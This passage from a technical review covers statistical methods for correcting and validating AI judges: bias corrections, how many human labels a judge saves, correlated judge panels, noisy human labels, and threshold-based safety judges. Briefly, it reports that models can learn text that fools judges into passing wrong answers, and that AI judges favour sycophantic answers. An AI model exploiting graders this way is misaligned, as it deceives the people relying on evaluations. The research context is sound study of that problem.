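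Fiedler points out that PPI++ generally needs new labels for each model, whereas Rogan–Gladen can do without them if the judge's error rates are the same for every model. When J differs between models, reusing the old rates can be worse than making no correction.

### Why single verdicts remain unreliable

PPI and Rogan–Gladen change the reported average but not the individual verdicts. Suppose the constructed judge chooses between two independent answers from the model that is right half of the time, and chooses at random when it passes both or fails both. Its choice is good 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a random choice and 75 per cent for a perfect judge's, so it achieves 60 per cent of the possible gain. For a pass/fail judge with fixed error rates, that share always equals J. Neither correcting the average nor recalibrating the scores with an increasing linear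 function changes J.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the highest-scored answer achieved only 21 per cent of the possible gain over a random choice. Most of the agreement came from GPT-5 giving lower scores on prompts that tended to get poor answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and two thirds of the pairs had tied scores.

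Asking the judge to compare two answers directly improved its choices more than any correction of the average could. On 7,000 pairs, this raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21 to 61 per cent, mainly because ties became rare. Both figures are higher than they would be on ordinary pairs, because about 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful answer. A correction that uses features, as CaLLM does, can also improve choices, because it can change which answer scores higher.

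Using the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct each verdict, then training a model on the results as rewards, has a further problem. For the constructed judge, a pass becomes (1 − 0.3)/0.6 = 1.17 and a fail becomes (0 − 0.3)/0.6 = −0.50. Good answers then receive an average reward of exactly 1 and bad answers 0. But 30 per cent of the bad answers still receive 1.17, more than the 1 they would have received without the correction.

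*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with imperfect automatic graders, notes that such corrections become noisy as J shrinks. Another correction, which uses only the rate at which the grader rejects good answers, failed when the grader's mistakes followed the model's own errors, even with the true error rates. According to the review, researchers had not tested either method against false passes that a model can learn to exploit.

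Such false passes are hard to eliminate. In one experiment described in the review, researchers retrained judges on text that had made them pass wrong answers. This greatly reduced false passes during training, but a new search still found text that made the retrained judges pass wrong answers 9 to 31 per cent of the time. A model that learned to write such text would lower the judge's specificity, and a correction based on the old specificity would then overstate how good the model's answers were.

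## How many human labels are needed, and whether more judges can replace them

All corrections for averages need human labels, so a judge's practical value is the number of labels it saves. With a well-chosen weight, that number depends on how many answers the judge scores and on ρ, the correlation between its scores and the human labels.

### What a judge is worth in labels

Putting the best weight into the variance formula for PPI++ gives, for n labelled and N unlabelled answers,

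variance = Var(Y)/n × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

With unlimited judged answers, the factor in brackets falls to 1 − ρ², so n labels are as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) labels without a judge. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, ρ² is 0.375 when the model is right half of the time, so 200 labels are as informative as 200/0.625 = 320. With 10,000 unlabelled answers the figure is 316, and with 800 it is 286, so the first 800 provide most of the benefit.

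*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the same relationship to plan a study. If 200 labels would be enough without a judge and ρ² is 0.7, then 65 labels and 2,000 judged answers give the same precision. At least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 labels are needed, however many answers the judge scores. For the constructed judge, the minimum is 125.

The plan's accuracy depends on the estimate of ρ², which is imprecise when it comes from a small pilot. If 30 labels give an estimate of 0.375, a rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.1 to 0.6. The judge would raise the value of each label by about a tenth if ρ² were 0.1, and would more than double it if ρ² were 0.6.

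### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of labels required. To see why, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and the judge's verdicts are also right on 90. The judge's 10 wrong verdicts are the bad answers it passes plus the good answers it fails. The model's 10 bad answers are those the judge passes plus those it fails. Both totals include the bad answers the judge passes, so it must fail as many good answers as bad ones. An answer it fails is therefore as likely to be good as bad.

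In the best case, the judge catches all 10 bad answers and also fails 10 good ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each label counts for 1.8. If the model's true pass rate and the judge's accuracy are both b, each label counts for at most 2b, which approaches 2 as b approaches 1. The counting argument covers only this case of equal accuracy, but the theorem also covers judges less accurate than the model, provided they agree with humans at least half of the time.

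The theorem compares how often the judge agrees with the human labels to how often the model passes. This is a fair comparison of their abilities when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Where checking is much easier, a weak model may judge a stronger one accurately, and the limit does not apply. Dorner and colleagues also show that a better judge, making half as many mistakes as the model, can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most four.

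"No method" in this theorem means no unbiased estimator that uses only pass/fail verdicts and labels. For judges that output probabilities, the proof covers only PPI with the best weight. The first theorem does not cover a correction that also uses the answers, as CaLLM does, although one can regard the judge and correction together as a new, more accurate judge.

An AI judge can agree with humans often and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. If humans approve 90 per cent of a model's answers, a program that passes 90 per cent of them at random has an average error of zero and agrees with the humans 82 per cent of the time, but its scores do not replace any human labels.

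Dorner and colleagues usually measured savings smaller than the limit. On MMLU, the multiplier for pass/fail verdicts exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, and was often well below two. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, it approached two for some models but never reached it. Using the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to the possible answers raised the multiplier, but only to slightly above two for a model 5 points less accurate than the judge. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50 per cent.

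A judge can also reduce the effective number of human labels if the correction gives it too much weight. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) used Qwen 2.5 7B to help estimate average human ratings. The model's raw scores raised the effective sample size by 2 per cent on general answers but lowered it by 40 per cent on code. A tuned weight would have kept the effective sample size on code roughly unchanged.

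The same judge saves fewer human labels when it grades a better model. If the constructed judge keeps its error rates but grades a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, ρ² falls from 0.375 to 0.24, and 200 human labels combined with the judge give the same precision as 264 human labels alone, instead of 320. ρ² falls because the better model gives fewer bad answers, while the judge still fails a tenth of the good ones.

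### Which answers to label

PPI assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample. Suppose an evaluator labels only answers that the constructed judge passed, perhaps to check that they are safe to release. The average error among them is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so PPI estimates a pass rate of 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, when the true rate is 0.50. Labelling more of the passed answers would narrow the confidence interval without removing this bias.

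The evaluator can still choose some answers more often than others, as long as the probabilities are known and the estimate reweights for them. The simplest way is to divide the answers by judge score, label a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and average the group results by size. With 200 labels, the constructed judge's passes get 120 and its fails get 80. The labels have a variance of 0.188 among passes and 0.109 among fails, and

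0.6 × 0.188 + 0.4 × 0.109 = 0.156

This equals the variance figure for PPI++ with the best weight. The 200 labels again give the precision of 320, but the estimate is now a weighted average of human labels and requires no fitting.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found a similar overlap in real data. They hid the labels in three sets of human preferences and revealed only those each method used. Once they had sampled proportionally from ten score bands, the best linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1 to 5 per cent. They recommend starting with this sampling and a plain weighted average.

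In theory, labelling more heavily where the judge predicts humans poorly can save more labels. The best number of labels for a group is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the errors that remain after correction. For the constructed judge, this rule gives 133 passes and 67 fails, which lowers the variance only from 0.156 to 0.154. Kim gives a more favourable case, with two groups of 500 answers and a ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match 200 human labels, the best split needs 94 labels and an even split needs about 102. The largest saving Kim reports is 12.9 per cent.

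That gain is easy to lose, because the evaluator has to guess where the judge is unreliable. Liu and colleagues found that unequal sampling increased the error when the judge's scores were confident despite real disagreement in the human outcomes. On a question-answering benchmark, learning the split from a first batch of labels beat a split based on scores alone for 17 of 19 systems, but the usual 95 per cent intervals then contained the true value only 88 to 94 per cent of the time. On preference data, the same method helped in one of eight cases.

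### Small labelled samples

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives advice for evaluations with fewer than 100 items and comes with evalstats, a free Python package that applies the advice. The package includes PPI-corrected versions of nine common significance tests. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition being compared, and the package doesn't report corrected results below 15.

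In the simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 made each human label worth about 1.5 labels on average, and at least 1.36 in the worst setting. At a ρ² of 0.2, the worst setting gave only 1.06, so Arawjo advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2. The constructed judge has a ρ² of 0.375, just short of the recommended 0.4.

Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's prompt on the answers later used for the correction. The judge would then fit those answers better than the rest, and the correction would underestimate the judge's error. Changing even a few words after looking through the judge's disagreements with the human labels counts as adjusting the prompt, so prompt development needs a separate set of labelled answers.

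Ratings need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with humans. When Arawjo ran ordinary tests on uncorrected ratings, false positives were most common where agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range many researchers call almost perfect. A likely reason is that an accurate judge adds little noise, so even a small bias in favour of one condition becomes statistically significant. Pass/fail verdicts were safer, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37 per cent at a kappa of 0.81.

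Perfect agreement on a small sample can make PPI understate uncertainty. If a judge matches humans on all 30 labelled answers, PPI estimates the judge's error as zero and adds no uncertainty for it. Yet a judge that is wrong on 9 per cent of answers would match on all 30 about once in 17 attempts. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial items per condition, one with a small positive error and one with a small negative error, and disclosing them.

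The number of labels also limits how flexible a correction can be. In the earlier comparison, a neural network beat a straight line on individual ratings only with the larger sample of 1,500 labels. With 100 labels, *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* found the line nearly twice as good at reproducing the distribution of the reference ratings. The paper estimates that the line gets most of its benefit from the first 30 to 50 labels. When several grading rubrics share a judge, a model that pools them can give usable estimates for a new rubric from as few as five labels, by assuming that the new rubric's line resembles the others. These figures come from one simulated judge with a mild curve. With a sharper curve, the network would overtake the line with fewer labels.

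### Why rare groups need so many labels

Testing a judge for bias takes more labels than correcting its average. Suppose a share g of the answers belongs to some group, such as answers in a particular language. With n labels, the difference between the average errors inside and outside the group has a standard error of

σ / √(n g (1 − g))

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. A test at the 5 per cent level detects a true difference δ with 80 per cent probability if δ is 2.8 standard errors, which requires

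n = 7.85 σ² / (δ² g (1 − g))

For the constructed judge, σ is 0.436. Detecting an error of 10 percentage points then takes:

| What is being tested | Independent labels needed |
|---|---|
| The mean error over all answers | 150 |
| A difference between two equal halves | 600 |
| A group with 10 per cent of the answers | 1,660 |
| A group with 5 per cent | 3,140 |
| A group with 1 per cent | 15,100 |

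A test of whether length bias differs between the judge's own answers and others' compares two differences. If the four kinds of answer (long and short, the judge's own and others') are equally common, the test needs about 2,400 labels, four times as many as a comparison of two halves of the sample. All of these figures can be higher when the sample includes several answers to the same prompt, as was true for the mean-error test.

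A judge that passes on a small sample could therefore still be badly unfair to rare groups. Two hundred labels would include about 10 from a group with a 5 per cent share, and the 95 per cent interval for the judge's extra error on that group would extend 28 points in each direction.

Oversampling the rare group greatly reduces the number of labels needed, if the evaluator can identify the group before labelling. Taking 300 labels from the rare group and 300 from the rest gives the same power as when each group makes up half the data, so 600 labels are enough, compared with 3,140 without oversampling. Estimates of the overall average must then give the rare group its true 5 per cent weight. An error of 10 points in this group shifts the overall average by only half a point, so an evaluator who needs only the average may decide the extra labels are not worth their cost.

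### When a second judge adds information

AI judges cost much less than human labelers, so an evaluator may want to add judges instead of collecting more human labels. Economists test whether a second forecast is worth adding by checking whether it helps predict the outcome once the first is known. If it does not, the first forecast encompasses the second. *Tests for Forecast Encompassing* (Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, 1998) defines this as the case in which the best weighted average of the two puts all the weight on the first.

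The Economics Network, which publishes teaching material, sets out a regression for this purpose by the economists Ray Fair and Robert Shiller. For two judges, it is

Y = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + v

If β₂ is zero, the second judge adds nothing to a recalibrated version of the first. *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall* (2019) describes a stricter test that requires a weight of exactly one on the first judge and zero on the second, so the first judge must also be correctly scaled. The error regression can also test encompassing if it includes the second judge's score, since the evaluator can observe that score. Harvey and colleagues found the ordinary regression test unreliable when errors are not normally distributed. Errors from yes/no labels are never normally distributed, so the test needs robust standard errors, clustered by prompt.

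The gain depends on how closely the two judges' scores are correlated. If both have the same correlation ρ with the labels and a correlation r with each other, the best combination explains a share

2ρ² / (1 + r)

of the variation in labels. For two copies of the constructed judge that make mistakes independently, r is 0.375 and the share is 0.545, so 200 labels do the work of 440. If r is 0.8, they do the work of only 343, against 320 with one judge.

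A second judge can be useful by itself but add nothing to the first. This happens when its correlation with the labels equals the first judge's correlation with the labels multiplied by r, the correlation between the two judges. For example, if the constructed judge is the first judge and r is 0.8, a second judge with a ρ² of 0.24 would get no weight, although alone it would make 200 labels worth 263. A simple average of the two judges' scores, after putting them on a common scale, would be less accurate than the first judge alone.

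*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) draws a similar distinction. When forecasters use different information, a simple average can beat the best of them. When one forecast already contains everything useful in the others, the aim of combining them is only to match that forecast. Judges that read the same text are closer to the second case, except where they differ in knowledge or in how they interpret the text.

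Averaging removes bias only if the judges' biases cancel. Hendry and Clements (2002) note that combining forecasts helps when one is too high and the other too low, but that bias has other remedies. For a judge, an intercept estimated from a few human labels is enough. Judges may also err in the same direction. Of the 33 judge configurations that Lyu and Thompson tested, 29 were harsher than the human raters, so an average over all of them would also be harsh.

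### Panels that make the same mistakes

Averaging K judges whose errors have equal variance and a correlation r multiplies that variance by (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. The inverse of this factor is the number of independent judges that would do as well:

effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

A panel's effective number of votes never exceeds 1/r, where r is the average correlation between its judges' errors, however many judges it has. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this number for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

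All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated voting schemes, even with access to the correct labels, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would be.

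Some of this correlation arises because confusing sentences can mislead people as well as models. On the same measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. But Kohli estimates that differences in item difficulty explain less than half of the panel's shortfall.

In a follow-up, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) increased the panel to 32 models and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. On that measure, the 32 judges were as accurate as two to four randomly chosen people.

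Choosing judges for their differences helps a little. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two. The best replacements ranked only between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, but they raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They helped because the models they replaced had mostly duplicated the others. The researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gain on new items would probably be smaller. Fitting the encompassing regression on one set of labels and checking it on another would be a fairer way to choose judges.

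Judges with a different design can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested two systems that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. For each system, it compared the 12 most confident errors in each of seven sets of ratings with the answers of three ordinary AI judges. The judges repeated 96.0 per cent of the errors made by the first system, Jev, and 86.5 per cent of those made by the second, Perplexity's Decider. If the mistakes had been independent, the expected rates would have been 50.3 and 47.9 per cent.

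The human labels may account for part of this overlap. Where several people had rated an item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items that divided the raters, and some of those "errors" may be reasonable readings. Still, the overlap limits how much extra judges help. A common way to save money is to accept a cheap judge's confident verdicts and send the rest to a better judge. Even with the best possible threshold, this method improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points when the second judge came from the vendors' cheaper ranges. No jury that took the median verdict was significantly more accurate than its best member.

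Errors that judges share also undermine attempts to do without human labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows how to recover unbiased results from several imperfect classifiers. The method requires the classifiers' errors to be independent, given the true label and other recorded information about the item. If two judges make the same mistakes for unrecorded reasons, their agreement looks like accuracy. The paper presents its method as a complement to validation with human labels.

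### Sharing the work among judges

A panel is more useful against biases that differ between its members. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose giving each answer to a single judge and rotating through the panel so that every judge grades equally often. This costs the same as using one judge. If each judge is harsher or more lenient than the panel average by a constant amount, these differences cancel exactly over a full rotation.

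They tested this on the 80 MT-Bench questions with five models that also served as judges. The variance of a model's average score has three relevant parts: differences between its answers to the same question (A), differences between judges (J) and remaining noise (E). For Llama 3.3 70B's answers, A was 0.24, J was 0.50 and E was 1.13. With five judgments per question, or 400 in all, the methods compare as follows. The variances leave out differences between questions, which affect every method equally, and the last column shows how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice:

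| Assignment | Variance × 400 | Value for Llama | Different top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random judge for everything | A + 400J + E | 203 | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | A + J + E | 1.87 | 33% |
| All five judges on each answer | 5A + E | 2.32 | 27% |
| Rotation | A + E | 1.37 | 20% |

Using all five judges on each answer leaves money for only one answer per question, so A counts five times. The rankings improve less than the variances because a judge that is equally harsh to every model does not change their order. On a second benchmark, of mental-health conversations, a single judge's top model differed from the panel's 20 per cent of the time, while all three methods that used several judges always matched the panel.

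Rotation reproduces the panel's average score, including any bias in it. Qwen 2.5 7B ranked its own answers joint first, while the other four judges ranked them last. If Qwen overrates its own answers by one point, their score under rotation is still 0.2 points too high. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that rotation does not reduce a bias shared by all the judges.

Correcting the bias that the judges share requires human labels, and the panel's scores can serve as f in PPI++. When judges rotate, only one judge scores each answer, so the regression should include a separate intercept for each judge. Otherwise, differences in harshness between judges count as noise, which lowers ρ² and reduces the number of labels that the panel saves.

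## When the human labels are noisy, biased or ambiguous

Only human labels can reveal the biases that AI judges share, but human labels have faults too. So far, Y has stood for both the verdict a careful human would give and the verdict recorded in the data. In this section, Y is the careful human's verdict and H is the recorded one.

### Random mistakes

Suppose first that people rate answers on a numerical scale and that H = Y + e, where the noise e averages zero whatever the answer, its features and the judge's score. Then

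H − f = (Y − f) + e

and Cov(H, f) = Cov(Y, f). The mean error, the Mincer–Zarnowitz slope and the coefficients of the error regression are therefore the same on average as with careful ratings. The noise only enlarges their standard errors. If it has the same variance as the judge's errors, an evaluator needs twice as many labels for the same precision.

Averaging several ratings reduces noise, but it can also make a judge look better than a human rater. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) compared a judge with the average of three ratings on each of 198 answers. The correlation was 0.56 for how technical the answers were and 0.42 for how helpful they were. Both figures exceeded the agreement between individual raters, which the paper attributes mainly to averaging. For example, if any two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.40, a fourth rater's scores would have a correlation of 0.52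 with the average of the other three, so a judge would need a correlation above 0.52 to do better than a human rater.

Mistakes in yes/no labels do more damage, because they always pull the labels of good answers down and those of bad answers up. Suppose graders flip a share ε of the labels at random. Humans then approve an answer either because it is good and they label it correctly, or because it is bad and they do not:

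E[H | f] = (1 − ε) E[Y | f] + ε (1 − E[Y | f]) = ε + (1 − 2ε) E[Y | f]

For a rational judge, E[Y | f] = f. If graders flip 10 per cent of the labels, this becomes

E[H | f] = 0.1 + 0.8 f

The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression therefore has an intercept of 0.1 and a slope of 0.8, and with enough labels the test wrongly rejects a perfectly rational judge. Graders approve 82 per cent of the answers the judge scores at 0.9 and 18 per cent of those it scores at 0.1, so the judge looks overconfident. If its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a test of the slope with about 360 independent labels rejects it 80 per cent of the time.

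Random flips in the human labels can also look like self-preference. Suppose 10 per cent of labels are flipped and a rational judge's own answers are good 90 per cent of the time. Graders then approve 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 82 per cent of those answers, so the judge seems to score them 8 points too high on average. If other models' answers are good half of the time, the judge's average error on them is zero. Including the judge's score in the error regression removes this false signal, because the flips make a rational judge's expected error depend only on its score.

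An evaluator who knows ε can replace H with (H − ε)/(1 − 2ε). When ε is 0.1, this turns a 1 into 1.125 and a 0 into −0.125. The regression then has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 again. The evaluator can estimate ε by giving some answers to two graders. If the graders make mistakes independently, they disagree on a share 2ε(1 − ε) of the answers, so a disagreement rate of 18 per cent implies an ε of 0.1.

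*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for a judge's sensitivity and specificity that also allows graders to make different numbers of mistakes on good and bad answers. Take the constructed judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and let half of the answers be good. Against labels with 10 per cent flips, its sensitivity appears to be 0.84 and its specificity 0.64. The judge and the grader both pass 42 per cent of the answers, and the judge alone passes another 18 per cent. Let a be the share of all answers that are good and pass the judge, and b the share that are bad and pass. Then

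0.9a + 0.1b = 0.42

0.1a + 0.9b = 0.18

The solution is a = 0.45 and b = 0.15. Dividing each by 0.5 recovers the true sensitivity of 0.9 and the true false-pass rate of 0.3.

This correction assumes that, among equally good answers, the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the human grader's. If a confident tone misleads both, they will agree on wrong verdicts, and the correction will overstate the judge's accuracy.

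### Biases that graders share

In another constructed example, careful experts would approve half of the confident answers and half of the hesitant ones, but the graders who label the data approve 60 per cent of the confident answers and 50 per cent of the hesitant ones. A judge that gives both kinds 0.50 is right by the experts' standard, but its average error on confident answers is +0.10 when measured against the graders' labels, and correcting it with the error regression raises those scores to 0.60. A judge with the same bias as the graders would pass every test.

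In general, the regression estimates the human bias minus the judge's bias. More labels make this estimate more precise, but they can't separate the two biases. The data would look the same if confident answers really were better and the graders had judged them correctly. The corrections for averages have the same limit. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method whose intervals remain valid no matter when an evaluator stops collecting labels. They stayed valid in simulations with strongly biased judges, and with judges that all failed on the same 8 per cent of items. But this guarantee comes from the random selection of items for human labelling, so it applies only to the average human label, which may differ from the true average.

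Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges chose sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user, about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while humans chose them about half the time. The gap of 25 to 35 points excludes any bias the judges share with humans. If a careful grader would choose such answers only 30 per cent of the time, the judges' bias would be 45 to 55 points, and correcting them to the human rate would leave a bias of 20 points.

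*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats human preferences as a noisy target rather than the truth, and reports agreement between graders where the data allow it. Low agreement is a sign of noise, but high agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias, because graders who all favor confident answers will agree with one another.

### Economic data that change after the forecast

Economists have a similar problem, because statistical agencies revise figures for years after first publishing them. In *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, Croushore (2025) tested professional forecasts of American corporate profits as a share of national output. The forecasts covered 1971 to 2023, when the share was between about 4 and 12 per cent. The same forecasts gave these results against four releases of the data:

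| Release used as the outcome | Mean error (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First complete release | 0.05 | 0.157 |
| First annual revision | 0.20 | below 0.001 |
| Last release before a major change of method | 0.20 | below 0.001 |
| Latest available | 1.21 | below 0.001 |

The forecasters were unbiased by the first standard and badly biased by the last. According to Croushore, there is no right answer to which release to use. In *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, Keane and Runkle (1990) chose the initial figures, and gave this choice as one reason they did not reject rationality when most earlier studies had.

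Some revisions to economic statistics correct mistakes, while others change what the statistic measures. In 2013, for example, the American government began to count intellectual property products in national output, which a forecaster in 1971 could hardly have foreseen. Human labels can change in the same two ways, when experts correct earlier grades or when a developer rewrites the grading instructions. An evaluator should use labels that follow the instructions the judge received to test whether it was rational, and labels that follow the current instructions to test whether it is still useful.

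Mixing the two kinds of label can make a correction much worse. Croushore estimated the forecasters' bias over the previous five years, added it to their next forecast and compared the result with the first complete release. The correction raised the typical error by 39 per cent when the bias estimates came from the latest data available at the time, but by only 5 per cent when they came from first complete releases.

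Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, asked whether early figures for American national output were rational forecasts of the final ones. If they were, nothing known when an early figure was published should predict its revision. If the early figures instead contained random measurement error, high ones would tend to be revised down and low ones up. Revisions to the figures for 1975 to 1982 were large but mostly unpredictable, which supports the view that the early figures were rational forecasts.

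The same test works on human graders, although Mankiw and Shapiro did not propose this use. An evaluator can have experts regrade a random sample of answers and regress the revision (the expert label minus the original label) on length, tone and authorship. This is the error regression with human graders in place of the judge. If length predicts the revision, the original graders had a length bias by the experts' standard.

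### Judges that should fear one error more

Even with perfect labels, a rational judge can look biased if one kind of error is worse than the other. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) describe such priorities with a single number α between 0 and 1. Writing e for the error Y − f, the penalty is

- α e² when the forecast is too low
- (1 − α) e² when the forecast is too high

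An α of 0.5 gives ordinary squared error. At 0.4, a forecast that is too high costs 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as much as one that is equally far too low, so a rational forecaster will tend to forecast low. Setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero gives

α = average of |e| over all items, counting only forecasts that are too high, divided by the average of |e|

In other words, α is the share of the total absolute error that comes from forecasts that are too high. It follows that

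mean error = (1 − 2α) × average of |e|

A judge with an α of 0.4 and a mean absolute error of one point will therefore have a mean error of +0.2, and the usual test will reject it. If its mean absolute error is 1.5 points on long answers and 1 point on short ones, its mean errors are +0.3 and +0.2. The judge appears to undervalue length, although it is only lowering its scores more where they are less certain. Elliott and colleagues show that the test can also miss a forecaster's irrational mistakes when they offset the effect of these priorities.

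Their method estimates α from the forecasts. The mean error alone can't test rationality, because some value of α will always explain it. With more variables, a rational forecaster's errors must imply the same α for each. If scores that are too high make up 40 per cent of the total absolute error on both long and short answers, an α of 0.4 explains both. If the shares were 60 per cent on long answers and 20 per cent on short ones, no single α would fit, and with enough data the test would reject rationality.

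Elliott and colleagues applied the method to 108 professional forecasters of American output growth, 90 of whom had forecast too low on average. The usual test rejected rationality for close to 30 per cent of them. Once the test allowed for unequal penalties, the rate fell to about 5 per cent, which is what chance alone would produce. Most estimates of α lay between 0.3 and 0.5, so a fairly mild difference in penalties could explain the apparent bias. But some forecasters contributed only 20 forecasts, and Elliott and colleagues warn that their test has little power in such small samples. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005) also found that allowing for unequal penalties could change whether official forecasts of budget deficits were judged rational.

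An evaluator who already knows the priorities doesn't need to estimate them. Patton and Timmermann replace the error with the derivative of the penalty, which can't be predicted from a rational forecaster's information. For the penalty above, this amounts to using e − (1 − 2α)|e| instead of e in the error regression.

### A safety judge with a 20 per cent threshold

Suppose a developer tells a safety judge to flag any message with at least a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. Here Y is 1 if the message is harmful, and f is 1 if the judge flags it. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) describes missing a harmful message as a critical failure, while blocking a safe one makes the product less useful. A 20 per cent threshold is right when a missed harm is four times as bad as a false alarm, because at that threshold flagging and not flagging have equal expected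 losses (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4).

In a constructed set of 1,000 messages, the judge knows the chance of harm exactly:

| Chance of harm | Messages | Harmful | Flagged at 20% | Flagged at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 14 | no | no |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | yes | no |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | yes | yes |

The judge flags 300 messages, of which 150 are harmful, and misses 14 other harmful messages. Its mean error is 0.164 − 0.300 = −0.136, so it seems to overstate harm by nearly 14 percentage points. But if a missed harm counts four times as much as a false alarm, the weighted total of its mistakes is 150 + 4 × 14 = 206. A threshold of 50 per cent would produce far fewer mistakes, 84 instead of 164, but a higher weighted total of 10 + 4 × 74 = 306.

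The method for estimating α doesn't work well on these flags, because it assumes that a forecaster can choose any number. Weighting missed harmful messages four times as heavily as false alarms corresponds to an α of 0.80, but false alarms make up 150 of the 164 mistakes, which gives an estimate of 0.91. A better test is to check groups of messages against the 20 per cent threshold. In any group that the judge could have recognised, at least 20 per cent of the flagged messages should be harmful, and at most 20 per cent of the others. This judge passes, because the harmful shares are 30 and 90 per cent among flagged messages and 2 per cent among the rest.

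Asking the judge for a probability avoids much of the problem, because the chance of harm does not depend on how serious each kind of mistake is. The developer can then set the threshold separately. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that calibrated probabilities let someone move the threshold when the seriousness of the mistakes changes. For example, if missed harms and false alarms became equally serious, the developer could raise the threshold to 50 per cent without changing the judge. Someone with only the flags could not do this, because a 30 per cent chance and a 90 per cent chance produce the same flag.

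A cautious judge may still overstate its probabilities. An evaluator can detect this with the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression and correct the probabilities before applying the threshold.

### Questions with more than one reasonable rating

Graders can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study cases where the instructions allow several reasonable ratings. For example, a comment may be toxic if taken literally but harmless if it is a joke between friends. Most studies make each grader choose one rating, but Guerdan and colleagues propose asking for a "response set" of every rating that could reasonably apply.

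When each grader picks a single rating, the labels lose information that no later analysis can recover. If half of the graders call a comment toxic, half may be sure that it is toxic and half sure that it is not, or every grader may find both ratings reasonable and pick one at random. A moderator who wants to remove anything that most people would find it reasonable to call toxic should remove the comment only in the second case, but the labels are the same in both.

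Judges and humans may also choose differently when more than one rating is acceptable, so a judge can agree with humans on the response set (the ratings each finds acceptable) but disagree on the single rating chosen. For summary fluency, Guerdan and colleagues estimated that models that chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one about 10 to 53 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

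Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They used each validation measure to select a judge, then checked how well that judge filtered content or estimated how common a property was. Judges selected by the standard measures performed up to 31 per cent worse than those selected with response sets. In an earlier version of the study, Mistral Small ranked first of eight models at judging toxicity when response sets were used, but seventh when humans had to choose one rating.

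The existing datasets contained only single choices from humans, so the researchers had to simulate the human response sets. They varied how often a grader who chose the negative rating would also accept the positive one, over the range they had estimated for the models. The 31 per cent is therefore evidence that standard validation can do this much harm, but it is not an estimate of the typical harm.

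They first recommend removing the ambiguity by telling graders how to settle unclear cases, for example with a "maybe" option for comments that fit both ratings. Where that is impossible, they recommend collecting response sets. For existing data, collecting both kinds of rating on a small sample may be enough. In their experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as complete information.

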